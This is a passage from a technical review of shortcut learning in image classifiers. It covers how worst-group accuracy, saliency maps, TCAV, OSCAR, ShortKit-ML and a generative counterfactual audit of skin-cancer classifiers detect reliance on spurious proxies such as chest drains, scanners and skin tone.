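| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

All 15 models that Yang, Lee and colleagues tested scored below chance on the original questions. This was almost inevitable because the set includes only questions that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o would have scored zero if it always gave the same answers, and other models score lower the more they share its mistakes. Llama 3.2 11B ties for the highest score on these questions although it does worse than the other three on random ones, perhaps because its errors are less like GPT-4o's. For the same reason, a newer model could score higher just by making different mistakes. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier,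 and their makers have since replaced them.

The generated pictures give a fairer test, but the 30-point rule lowers those scores too. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time whether or not the cue is present. With ten pictures of each kind, about 11% of the time it will still score at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue. If three such models make independent errors, about 29% of harmless cues would pass the rule. Of the 194 cues tested, 124 (64%) passed, so chance cannot explain most of them, though it may account for many.

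The last column also makes a poor control because it contains different questions. The ten pictures without the cue would be a better comparison, but the researchers used them only to select questions. Some of the 124 kinds are not really proxies. Mistaking a mannequin for a person, for example, means confusing two things that look alike rather than relying on something nearby.

Training on the generated pictures raised one model's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on original questions containing types of cue it had not seen in training, but lowered its accuracy on random questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that some of models' ordinary performance depends on shortcuts. The model may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is wrong in nearly all the training examples but right for most ordinary questions.

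### How real proxies differ from the Waterbirds background

Each row of the table lists one property of the Waterbirds background, a real case that lacks it, and the step of the worst-group calculation that becomes difficult as a result.

| Property | Waterbirds | Real case | Step it upsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of proxies | One planted | Hip films: scanner, department, order priority and others | Listing the groups, whose number multiplies with each proxy |
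| Known in advance | Yes | Mount Sinai's scanners, noticed only by viewing the films | Assigning images to groups, since nobody recorded the proxy |
| Values | Land or water | Contrast and sharpness of COVID-19 films | Drawing the boundary between groups |
| Place in the image | Outside the bird's outline | Race, readable from most parts of a chest film | Filling rare groups, since no cut-out can create the missing combinations |
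| Link to the label | Arranged by the researchers | A drain, inserted because the lung collapsed | Interpreting a low score, since undrained collapses also tend to be smaller |
| Stability | Two fixed kinds of scene | Hospital identity, with a new value at every new hospital | Taking the minimum, since the new hospital's group is not in the test |
| Link to the subject | Scene assigned separately from the bird | COVID-19 sets whose uninfected patients are small children | Computing accuracy, since the set has no infected children |

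Of the problems in the table, an unrecorded proxy is more serious than a large number of proxies or a graded one, because it leaves no sign in the results. The other two make the calculation less precise and more dependent on the auditor's choices, but the auditor can see and report the difficulty. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual practice of dividing medical images by recorded categories cannot reveal failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal. At Mount Sinai, groups based on age and sex would have looked complete but missed the difference between scanners.

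Once auditors have named the proxy, they can see which groups are empty. In the COVID-19 sets, the group "child with COVID-19" contains no films, so its accuracy is undefined, and adding more films from the same sources won't change that. Software that skips empty groups will report the lowest accuracy among the remaining groups, which will be 100% for a classifier that only distinguishes adults from children.

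Worst-group accuracy guarantees a buyer a minimum accuracy only for the groups tested. A new hospital's films form new groups, with their own scanners and image processing, so the minimum measured at other hospitals doesn't apply to them.

In the chest drain example, an auditor can compute the classifier's accuracy for every group and still not know why it is low for one of them. In the hypothetical hospital, the size of the lung collapse could explain nearly all of the accuracy gap between groups.

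### Whether a drain can be legitimate evidence

A defender of the classifier could argue that the drain is legitimate evidence. Doctors insert drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a patient with a drain is more likely to have a collapsed lung, and a radiologist would notice the drain too. On this view, a classifier that ignored the drain would discard useful information.

The reply is right about the statistics. In the invented hospital, 160 of the 200 collapsed lungs have a drain. Suppose that 40 of the other 9,800 films also show one, inserted to remove fluid. A film with a drain then has an 80% chance of showing a collapsed lung, compared with 2% for films in general. The absence of a drain is evidence as well:

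$$\frac{P(\text{no drain} \mid \text{collapse})}{P(\text{no drain} \mid \text{no collapse})} = \frac{0.20}{0.996} \approx 0.2$$

A classifier that has learned this ratio divides the odds of a collapse by five whenever a film shows no drain. This adjustment is correct for the hospital's archive of films as a whole.

Dividing the odds of a collapsed lung by five because no drain is visible is wrong for patients who have just arrived in the emergency department. None of them has a drain yet, so the probability of seeing no drain is close to 1 with or without a collapse, and the ratio of the two probabilities should also be 1. If the classifier alerts staff when the probability of a collapse reaches 10%, and 2% of new patients have one, an alert is justified once the lung's appearance is about 5 times as likely with a collapse as without one. Because the classifier still divides the odds by five,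 it alerts staff only when the appearance is about 27 times as likely, and so it will miss less obvious collapses in untreated patients.

The drain doesn't help with checking on patients after treatment either. They all have one, so it can't distinguish lungs that have re-expanded from those that haven't. It is informative only when treated and untreated patients are mixed, and then the staff already know who has a drain because they put it in. A researcher could reasonably let a classifier use drains to search old films and count how many patients ever had a collapsed lung, but it is hard to think of a use for such a classifier at the bedside.

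Whether a cue is legitimate thus depends on when someone uses the classifier and what they already know. Age is easier to defend in fracture detection, because older people break their hips more often and a patient's age doesn't depend on the diagnosis. Even so, the doctor reading the result knows the patient's age and may count it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image classifier's score with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, and it would not arise in a system that decided without a doctor. Badgeley and colleagues accept that such a system could benefit from patient and care variables.

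Tests at other hospitals won't show whether a cue is legitimate. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a classifier that detects drains might do well at every hospital and still be of little clinical use. The auditor has to ask what the buyer wants the classifier for. If the buyer wants to find untreated collapses, the relevant figure from the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues is the AUC of 0.77 on collapsed lungs without a drain, whatever explains that score. The explanation matters to the developer, since a classifier that relies on drains needs different training data, while one that performs poorly on small collapses may need sharper images.

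## Tests of tools that search for unnamed proxies

An auditor can't calculate worst-group accuracy for a proxy that nobody has thought of. Researchers found Mount Sinai's reversed emergency films and the missing chest drains by looking through images by hand. Several kinds of software are meant to speed up this search. To test them, researchers usually plant a proxy in the training images, train a network on those images and check whether the tool leads a user to the proxy.

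### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives every pixel a score for its influence on the classifier's answer and displays the scores as a heat map. In the simplest version, the score of pixel $p$ is the slope of the network's output $F_c$ for class $c$ with respect to that pixel:

$$M_p = \left|\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Calculating the slope requires the network's weights. A pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the output a lot. The heat maps for CLIP instead estimated the effect of removing a whole object by blocking regions, and the two measures can differ. If a hospital tag on an X-ray has already pushed the output close to its maximum, slightly darkening the tag makes little difference, and the slope map may not highlight it. Other versions are meant to produce more reliable maps. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies of the image, integrated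 gradients adds them up as the image fades in from a blank one, and guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether these maps reveal a proxy that the user doesn't already suspect. They trained networks to judge bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade X-rays of knees and to recognise dog breeds. In the training images of one class, they planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the proxy, they added it to test images and measured how often the prediction switched to the class $j$ that it had accompanied in training:

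$$\text{Spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with the proxy}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

They called a network "spurious" if this score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three proxies. They then compared maps using structural similarity, an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

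| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks, films with the tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal networks, films without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

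When a film contains the tag, saliency maps highlight it for the network that relies on it and, somewhat less, for the network that does not rely on it. On the dog photographs, the simple gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relies on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it.

The last row covers a user who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at films without it. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the two networks' maps are alike on these films, nothing will alert the user. They conclude that the maps fail to reveal the proxy, but only guided backpropagation gives highly similar maps for the two networks, and the other three methods give quite different ones. Their conclusion is still plausible, because an auditor has no normal network for comparison and a map of a film without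 a tag can't highlight a tag.

None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background. Saliency maps show where the influential pixels are, but a user who sees the background highlighted still has to work out that the blur matters rather than something in the scene.

### Whether people notice the proxy

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two tools that explain a network in other ways. With TCAV, the user collects example images of a concept, such as hospital tags, and fits a linear classifier that separates their features from those of other images. The classifier gives a direction in the network's feature space. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which moving the features in that direction raises the output for the class. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it was less reliable for the blur.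 It gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. But when the researchers tested only ordinary clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal networks.

The other tool ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image contained the proxy, more of the top-ranked training images contained it for a spurious network than for a normal one. The user still has to choose a test image that contains the proxy.

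In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew about the possible proxies in advance. People who knew about the proxies and saw TCAV results gave a median rating of 2 to a network that relied on a proxy, the only median below 3 for such a network. People who saw only the network's predictions gave these networks a median of 4, even when they had been warned about the proxies.

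Unwarned participants given SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a median of 3. This suggests that the explanations helped a little, but a 3 is not a clear rejection. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the proxy is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. However, only a study with users can show whether they notice any useful information an explanation contains.

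### Clustering a classifier's errors

In slice discovery, the auditor runs the classifier on labelled images, turns each image into a list of features and groups images that have similar features and high error rates. A person or a language model then looks at each group, or slice, and tries to name what its images have in common. The features can come from the classifier itself or from another network, so some versions don't require the classifier's weights. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses features from a model trained on both images and text, so it can match a slice with a written description.

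Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that a slice can identify images on which a classifier does badly without revealing whether a proxy is responsible. In the invented hospital, the classifier missed 20 collapsed lungs, 12 of which had no drain and at least 14 of which were small. If these films formed a slice, a person might reasonably name it "small collapses" or "no drain". Both names would be accurate, so the auditor would need another test, such as removing drains from films, to find out which property causes the errors.

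Slice discovery also can't find a proxy that causes no errors in the test images, such as age in the COVID-19 collections whose uninfected patients were all children.

Language models can suggest names for slices, but results so far indicate that even their plausible explanations need checking. AI models gave inconsistent descriptions of the subsets that OODSelect found. For SpuriVerse, human reviewers accepted only about one in nine of the errors that GPT-4o attributed to spurious cues, although GPT-4o was judging individual errors there rather than slices.

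### Comparing maps from three networks

An auditor may suspect an attribute without knowing where it shows in the image, as with a patient's sex on a chest X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR for this case. OSCAR requires the audited network's weights, images with attribute labels, and two more networks. One learns the original task from data in which the attribute is roughly balanced, and the other learns to predict the attribute.

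OSCAR makes a saliency map for each network and each test image, divides the maps into regions and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes the median rank of each region over all the images. If the audited network relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network more than the balanced network's ranking can explain. OSCAR measures this with a partial correlation. If $r_{TA}$ is the correlation between the rankings of the audited and attribute networks, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are their correlations with the balanced network, the partial correlation is

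$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_{TA}$ is 0.6. If the other two correlations are both 0.3, $\rho$ is 0.56. If they are 0.7 and 0.8, $\rho$ is only 0.09, because all three networks emphasise much the same regions.

OSCAR tests whether a correlation is significant by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and checking how often chance produces one as strong. This treats the regions as independent, but neighbouring regions of a saliency map tend to have similar values. The main experiments used Grad-CAM, which takes its map from one of the network's last layers. In ResNet-50 that map has only 7 by 7 squares, and OSCAR enlarges it before dividing it into as many as 256 regions. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation would have to be about 0.12 with 256 independent regions, but about 0.28 with 49. The test may therefore raise too many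 false alarms when the correlation is weak.

The correlations in the main experiments were much stronger, between 0.85 and 0.97 on CelebA, between 0.76 and 0.92 on chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lungs, and 0.89 on brain scans labelled for Alzheimer's disease. The attribute was gender or sex in every case, and Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues had made it match the label in 99.5% of the training images for the first two datasets and about 98% of the brain scans. On CelebA and the chest X-rays, these networks had worst-group accuracies of 17% to 35%, so an auditor with the required attribute labels would already have seen that something was wrong. OSCAR adds information about where in the image the attribute influences the network. On CelebA, its maps highlighted the lower part of the face.

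As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the partial correlation fell towards zero on chest X-rays and below zero on CelebA. Some decline is inevitable, because the audited network increasingly resembles the balanced one. To estimate a false-alarm rate, one would need to run OSCAR on many networks that don't rely on the attribute and count how many it flags. The auditor should also check the sign of the correlation, because a negative correlation can also be significant in the shuffling test.

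Stronger evidence comes from changing the network's internal calculations. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues weakened the features in regions linked to gender and strengthened those in regions linked to the task. On CelebA, this raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. The same adjustments in randomly shifted places left it at 21.1% on average, so the highlighted regions evidently affect the network's answers. On chest X-rays, the method gained about four points with ResNet-50 but lost about one with InceptionV3.

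### Proxies that appear in different places

OSCAR's median over all images can hide a proxy whose position varies between images. If a tag is in the left corner of some films and the right corner of others, neither corner may stand out in the combined ranking. Achara, Manickam and colleagues therefore calculate the partial correlations separately for each image. They make one map of the regions where the audited network agrees with the attribute network, and another of the regions where it agrees with the balanced network. They then use nonnegative matrix factorisation to describe each image's pair of maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, or "shortcut groups".

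A region's brightness on these maps depends on the product of two numbers, which measure how far each network's ranking of the region departs from what the third network would predict. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so a region can be bright because both networks gave it less importance than expected. The researchers acknowledge this and warn against treating the maps as proof of what causes a prediction.

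They tested the patterns on five datasets in which they had strengthened the link between a known attribute and the label. They estimated the error rate for each pattern on half of the test images, used these rates to rank the other half by risk, and measured the share of errors that fell in the riskiest 20% of images. A random 20% would contain about 20% of the errors. The table compares the eight patterns with two simpler rankings, with results for a vision transformer first and ResNet-50 second.

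| Dataset and attribute | Patterns from both maps | Patterns from the attribute maps alone | Low agreement with the balanced network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 63.5%, 59.3% | 30.8%, 29.0% | 64.8%, 63.5% |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 57.1%, 40.2% | 25.8%, 23.6% | 60.8%, 43.0% |
| Waterbirds, background | 48.1%, 73.8% | 22.6%, 20.4% | 46.2%, 79.5% |
| Camelyon17, hospital | 43.4%, 46.2% | 23.7%, 25.0% | 55.3%, 53.6% |
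| Skin lesions, image source | 40.2%, 31.5% | 24.2%, 22.7% | 44.2%, 34.5% |

The patterns are useful for selecting images to check when the correct labels are unknown. On CelebA, the vision transformer gets about 13% of all test images wrong, but about 41% of those the patterns rank in the top fifth. Used alone, the maps that are supposed to locate the proxy find only slightly more errors than chance. Ranking images by low agreement with the balanced network finds more errors than the patterns do in nine of the ten cases.

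That agreement may be low because each map explains the label that its own network predicted. If the audited network predicts "not blond" and the balanced network predicts "blond", the maps explain different labels and will tend to differ. An auditor who has trained a balanced network could find these images by comparing the two networks' predictions, without making any maps.

The selected images also vary between training runs. Pairs of networks trained the same way shared 26% to 53% of the images in their top fifths, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

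Masking the proxy regions gave mixed results. If the maps locate the proxy, covering those regions should reduce the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. Covering an eighth of the image did so in three of four tests on chest X-rays. On Waterbirds the gap grew in all four tests, by 1 to 7 points, perhaps because so much of the background remained visible. Changing the network's internal features worked better. Weakening the proxy regions and strengthening the task regions, using the eight patterns, reduced the average gap on every dataset. But weakening the proxy regions alone didn't reliably help on Camelyon17 or the skin lesions, where the sources differ in properties that affect the whole image, such as staining, colour and resolution.

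### Encoded and used information

Some auditing tools examine a network's features, the numbers it calculates just before assigning a label. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from these features. A successful probe shows that the network encodes the attribute, but not that it uses the attribute to assign a label.

In the two-signal model, the core-only classifier and the proxy user both receive the core signal $c$ and the proxy signal $s$, so a probe that checks whether $s$ is above zero is equally accurate for both. On images where the background is independent of the bird, the probe identifies the background correctly 84% of the time. Changing the background, however, changes 14.9% of the proxy user's answers and none of the core-only classifier's.

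In a real network, the last layer typically multiplies the features $h$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds the results. If changing the attribute shifts the features by $v$, the output changes by

$$w \cdot (h + v) - w \cdot h = w \cdot v$$

A probe can succeed whenever $v$ is large compared with the other variation in the features. Even then, the output stays the same if $w \cdot v$ is zero, which happens when the last layer gives no weight to that direction or when its effects cancel out.

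Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues found this pattern in their trained networks. On CelebA, a probe predicted gender from ResNet-50's features with an AUC of 0.982 when the network was trained on heavily skewed data and 0.972 when it was trained on balanced data. In four of their five comparisons, balancing the data lowered the probe's AUC by less than 0.04, although the balanced networks had much higher worst-group accuracy. An auditor using only the probe would have seen almost no difference between the skewed and balanced networks.

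Encoded demographic information can still be a useful warning, since Yang, Zhang and colleagues found larger disparities in models whose features encoded more of it. A linear probe can miss information that a network encodes in a more complicated way, so a failed probe offers limited reassurance. A successful probe can also mislead if the auditor scores it on the images used to fit it. With 1,491 films and 768 features, a linear boundary can perfectly separate random labels about nine times out of ten.

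### Thirteen detectors that disagree

ShortKit-ML, software by Cajas and colleagues, combines many tests of a network's features. To use it, an auditor needs the features, the correct labels and labels for the suspected attribute, but not the network's weights. The researchers compared 13 tests, including probes, clustering, statistical tests on individual features and geometric comparisons of the groups.

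Besides the chest X-rays from Stanford, Cajas and colleagues used X-rays from Boston, photographs from CelebA and artificial features. They made the artificial features by drawing random numbers, then planted a proxy by shifting a few of the numbers by a known amount for one of two groups. This experiment used no images or classifier, so it could measure encoding but not reliance.

The table shows five of the tests. The X-ray columns cover seven networks on the Stanford films and four on the Boston films. The shifts are in standard deviations.

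| Test | Smallest planted shift always detected | X-rays, sex | X-rays, race | CelebA, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.5 | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 | Yes |
| Statistical test of each feature | 0.2 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | Yes |
| Geometric comparison | 0.2 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | Yes |
| Clustering | 0.8 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | No |
| Generalised cross-entropy | None | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | Yes |

The statistical and geometric tests were the most sensitive of these five to planted shifts but never flagged the X-rays. Clustering detected only larger planted shifts, but it flagged sex and race in every X-ray test. Generalised cross-entropy relies on signs of a proxy in how a classifier learns, which may explain why it missed shifts in artificial features.

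Cajas and colleagues interpret such disagreements as information about how a network encodes an attribute. They suggest, for example, that sex is easy to read with a linear probe while race is more spread out. Thresholds and false alarms could also produce the disagreements. The geometric comparison always gave a false alarm on sets of 256 or more random features, yet it never flagged the X-rays, even with 768 features. Its behaviour on artificial data was evidently a poor guide to its behaviour on real features.

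To reduce false alarms, the researchers require several tests to agree. Twelve tests could run on the artificial features. A rule requiring at least seven positives gave no false alarms, missed every shift of 0.2 and detected every shift of 0.5 or more. In practice, the result depends on only five of the tests, because three are always positive and four never detected a planted shift. At least four of those five must be positive to reach seven. With 512 features, two of the five also always give false alarms, so two more false positives would be enough for the rule to give a false alarm.

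### What success on planted proxies means

The table lists the access each tool needs and its main test results. For saliency maps, the two ranges measure their similarity to a map of the tag alone, across all tasks and methods.

| Tool | Needs a named proxy | Access | Proxies in the tests | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | No | Weights | Planted | 0.47–0.88 if the network relied on the tag, 0.41–0.81 if not |
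| TCAV | Yes | Weights, examples of the proxy | Planted | Found the tag and stripes, struggled with the blur |
| OSCAR | Yes | Weights, attribute labels, two extra networks | Real attributes with a strengthened link to the label | Partial correlations of 0.76–0.97 |
| Shortcut groups | Yes | As for OSCAR | Known attributes with a strengthened link to the label | 31.5–73.8% of errors in the top fifth of images |
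| ShortKit-ML | Yes | Features, task and attribute labels | Planted shifts and real attributes | Seven-test rule: all shifts of 0.5 or more, no false alarms on random features |

Four of the five tools need the user to name the proxy first, so they can help confirm or locate a suspected proxy but can't replace the search that Zech and colleagues did by looking through films. Saliency maps don't need the proxy to be named, but people in the user study couldn't reliably use them to reject a network that relied on a spurious feature.

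These tests share some of Waterbirds' problems. The experimenters know the proxy, usually plant only one, and make it strong enough for the network to depend on it. Adebayo and colleagues chose networks with spurious scores above 0.85 or below 0.1, which leaves out networks that rely moderately on the proxy. With Waterbirds' training proportions, the proxy user in the two-signal model would have a spurious score of about 0.16 for water. It would be neither spurious nor normal by their definitions, even though it loses 15 percentage points of accuracy when the background conflicts with the bird.

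Failure on a planted proxy is therefore more informative than success. If people using a tool miss a tag that determines most of a network's answers, they will probably also miss a weaker one they don't suspect. Finding a strong tag is much weaker evidence that they would find a slight difference in contrast, or several proxies that occur together.

With natural proxies, researchers usually don't know whether a network relies on them. ShortKit-ML can report that features from real X-rays reveal a patient's sex, but without evidence that the network relies on sex, researchers can't tell whether this is a correct detection or a false alarm. A better test could use natural proxies for which there is already other evidence of reliance, such as the chest drain or the watermark in ImageNet's carton images. Researchers could give the classifier and its images to people who don't know the proxy,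 along with similar classifiers trained without it, and count correct discoveries and false alarms.

False alarms matter more as the search gets wider. Suppose an auditor examines 100 possible proxies and the classifier relies on five of them. A tool that detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag, on average, four real proxies and nine or ten that the classifier does not rely on. The auditor would then have to test each flagged proxy by another method, such as editing the images.

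## Audits of classifiers in use

Researchers have audited few finished products for reliance on proxies, partly because some makers refuse to release the model weights. The most thorough audit is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a May 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues. They examined how five classifiers, including two that anyone can download to a phone, distinguish melanoma from harmless moles and other look-alikes.

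| Classifier | What the researchers tested | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Scanoma | The network from the Android app | Public smartphone app |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | The network from the Android app, with different image resizing | Public smartphone app |
| ModelDerm 2018 | The published academic version | A later version has approval for use in Europe |
| DeepDerm | A reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | None reported |
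| SIIM-ISIC | A retrained, smaller version of a competition winner, with 3 networks instead of 90 | None reported |

Only the two apps were in public use in roughly the form that the researchers tested, and even for those apps, the researchers examined the network rather than the whole app. Smart Skin Cancer Detection asks the user to draw a box around the lesion and stretches the contents into a square, whereas DeGrave and colleagues cropped the centre of each image. The scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.92.

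### A generator trained against each classifier

The researchers didn't start from a list of suspected proxies. They trained a generative model to redraw a photograph so that the classifier's answer would change, then asked dermatologists what was different. The generator $G$ receives an image and a target score, and its training minimises a sum of three penalties:

$$L_G = L_{\text{realism}} + L_{\text{target}} + 3\,L_{\text{similarity}}$$

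The realism penalty is high when another network, the discriminator, can distinguish the generated image from a real photograph. The target penalty grows as the classifier's score on the generated image moves away from the target. The similarity penalty is high when the generator cannot turn the generated image back into something close to the original.

DeGrave and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by judgement. They lowered it from 100, the value the method's inventors had suggested, until they could see differences between the generated images. A lower weight allows larger edits, so the size of an edit depends on the weight as well as on the classifier.

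They trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection has 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. The other has 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

A generator can mislead an auditor by changing details that are only correlated with melanoma in its training images. DeGrave and colleagues found this fault in the original method by adding a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train a generator. The classifier had not been trained on images with such dots, so there was no reason to expect it to use them, but the generator still changed the dot. The original discriminator compared generated images only with real images that had the target score, which rewarded the generator for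 copying whatever those images had in common. When the researchers changed the discriminator to compare generated images with real images of any score, the generator no longer changed the dot.

This is a better control than most image-editing studies have, although a dot in the corner is fairly easy for the generator to leave unchanged. If two properties usually occur together, an image with only one of them may look unrealistic, so the generator may change both even if the classifier responds to only one.

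### What two dermatologists saw

For each photograph and classifier, the researchers generated a benign version and a malignant version, with scores on opposite sides of the classifier's cutoff. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other instead of with the original, so any flaw the generator added to both should cancel out, like the rough edges in ImageNet-9's two sets of pasted objects.

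Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible flaws. A photograph stayed in the study only if its generated versions were good enough for all five classifiers. The final set had 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermatoscope images, which gave 960 pairs across the classifiers. Because the set includes only images that the generators could alter cleanly, it may not be typical of what users submit.

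Both dermatologists then judged the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to look malignant. In each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After each had judged 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a list to speed up the remaining judgments, but the dermatologists could still add new descriptions.

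They noted darker pigment in the lesion more often than any other difference, for every classifier and both kinds of image. Darker pigment usually moved the classifier's output toward malignant, as it would a dermatologist's judgement. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, which were missing from its training data. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil, which are recognised signs of melanoma.

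Other differences were in the surrounding skin:

- Pronounced skin grooves made Scanoma's and ModelDerm's answers more benign. In one case, Scanoma wrongly called a harmless lesion malignant partly because the skin around it lacked them.
- Hair usually made the answer more benign on dermatoscope images, but it could have the opposite effect on clinical photographs.
- Brown spots on the surrounding skin pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant".
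- A pinker background also had different effects on different classifiers. For SIIM-ISIC, the dermatologists noted this difference in 42% of dermatoscope pairs.

Some of these features may not be spurious. Brown spots can reflect years of sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, and hair and skin grooves give clues to the lesion's location or the patient's age. DeGrave and colleagues call the medical relevance of such cues debatable, but consider reliance on lighting or colour balance almost certainly undesirable.

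How often the dermatologists noted a difference doesn't measure how strongly a classifier relies on it. A faint tint might change a score greatly without either dermatologist noticing it, and hair can matter only in photographs where hair is plausible. Agreement with the dermatologists was also a poor guide to accuracy, since Scanoma agreed with them most about which image looked malignant but other classifiers were more accurate.

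### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

To check one of these findings without a generator, the researchers changed the tint of every dermatoscope image by a formula. They used a colour system that stores brightness separately from two colour coordinates, $u^*$ and $v^*$, and moved those coordinates a fixed distance in different directions:

$$(u^*, v^*) \;\to\; (u^* + 20\cos\theta,\; v^* + 20\sin\theta)$$

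The angle $\theta$ sets the tint. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma scores and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The published comparison covers only scores, so it doesn't show how often the predicted label changed. A shift of 0.17 is most likely to change the label when a lesion's score is already near the cutoff.

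The tint also changes the recorded colour of the lesion, and doctors use colour to help recognise melanoma. But a pink lamp changes the photograph in much the same way without changing the lesion, so a classifier whose score changes with the tint relies on a property of the photograph, even if the pixels responsible lie inside the lesion. A saliency map would highlight those pixels, and relying on them would seem reasonable because they are part of the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues tried three kinds of saliency map and learned little except that the SIIM-ISIC classifier may focus on the lesion.

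Because the same cue had opposite effects on DeepDerm and Scanoma, an auditor who finds that a cue affects one skin classifier has good reason to test it on another, but not to assume that it causes the same kind of error there.

### Lighting, skin tone and refused weights

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the clinical photographs, and it was consistently associated with malignant predictions. It was most noticeable for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The classifiers may treat dark skin as a sign of cancer or respond to shadow or underexposure. The generators didn't distinguish between these possibilities.

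DeGrave and colleagues argue that a response to either lighting or skin tone would be a concern, because makers often tune cameras for light skin and a classifier sensitive to exposure could still treat dark-skinned patients differently. Better instructions for taking photographs could reduce a lighting problem, but correcting a response to skin tone itself would require different training. Photographing the same lesions under several lights would help distinguish the two, since each patient's skin tone would stay the same.

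The accuracy results can't establish why all five classifiers did poorly on 282 clinical images from Stanford that none of them had trained on. The images include more dark skin, but also rare conditions and probably more difficult lesions, since every patient had needed a biopsy.

Training a generator against a classifier requires the classifier's weights. Apps that run a classifier on the phone contain its weights, so the researchers could extract two networks from downloaded apps. Makers of other prominent classifiers refused to share their weights. ModelDerm's developers withheld the latest version because of commercial plans, so the audit covered a 2018 predecessor instead of the version with European approval.

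The colour test, by contrast, needs only images and the scores the classifier gives them, so an outsider could run it on any product that accepts uploaded pictures. The weights helped DeGrave and colleagues find the cue, but confirming it did not require the weights.

### Household objects in commercial cloud services

Most outside audits of commercial classifiers have examined only their outputs. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook tested object-recognition services that Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM were offering to customers in February 2019, along with one openly available network. The test photographs did not come from the services' customers.

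The photographs came from a version of Dollar Street covering 264 homes in 54 countries, and the researchers used 117 kinds of household object. They counted an answer as correct if a human annotator thought any of the system's top five labels matched the object.

Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with a monthly income below \$50 than for those above \$3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. Each income bracket had roughly 2,370 images, so the margin of error would be at most two points if the images were independent. The real margin is wider because photographs from the same home resemble each other, but all six systems showed the same pattern.

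DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes, based on examples. Objects such as dish soap look different in different places, and some objects appear in unfamiliar surroundings, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. Only the second would involve reliance on a proxy. With the first, a classifier that had never seen a bar of dish soap could fail even if it ignored the room.

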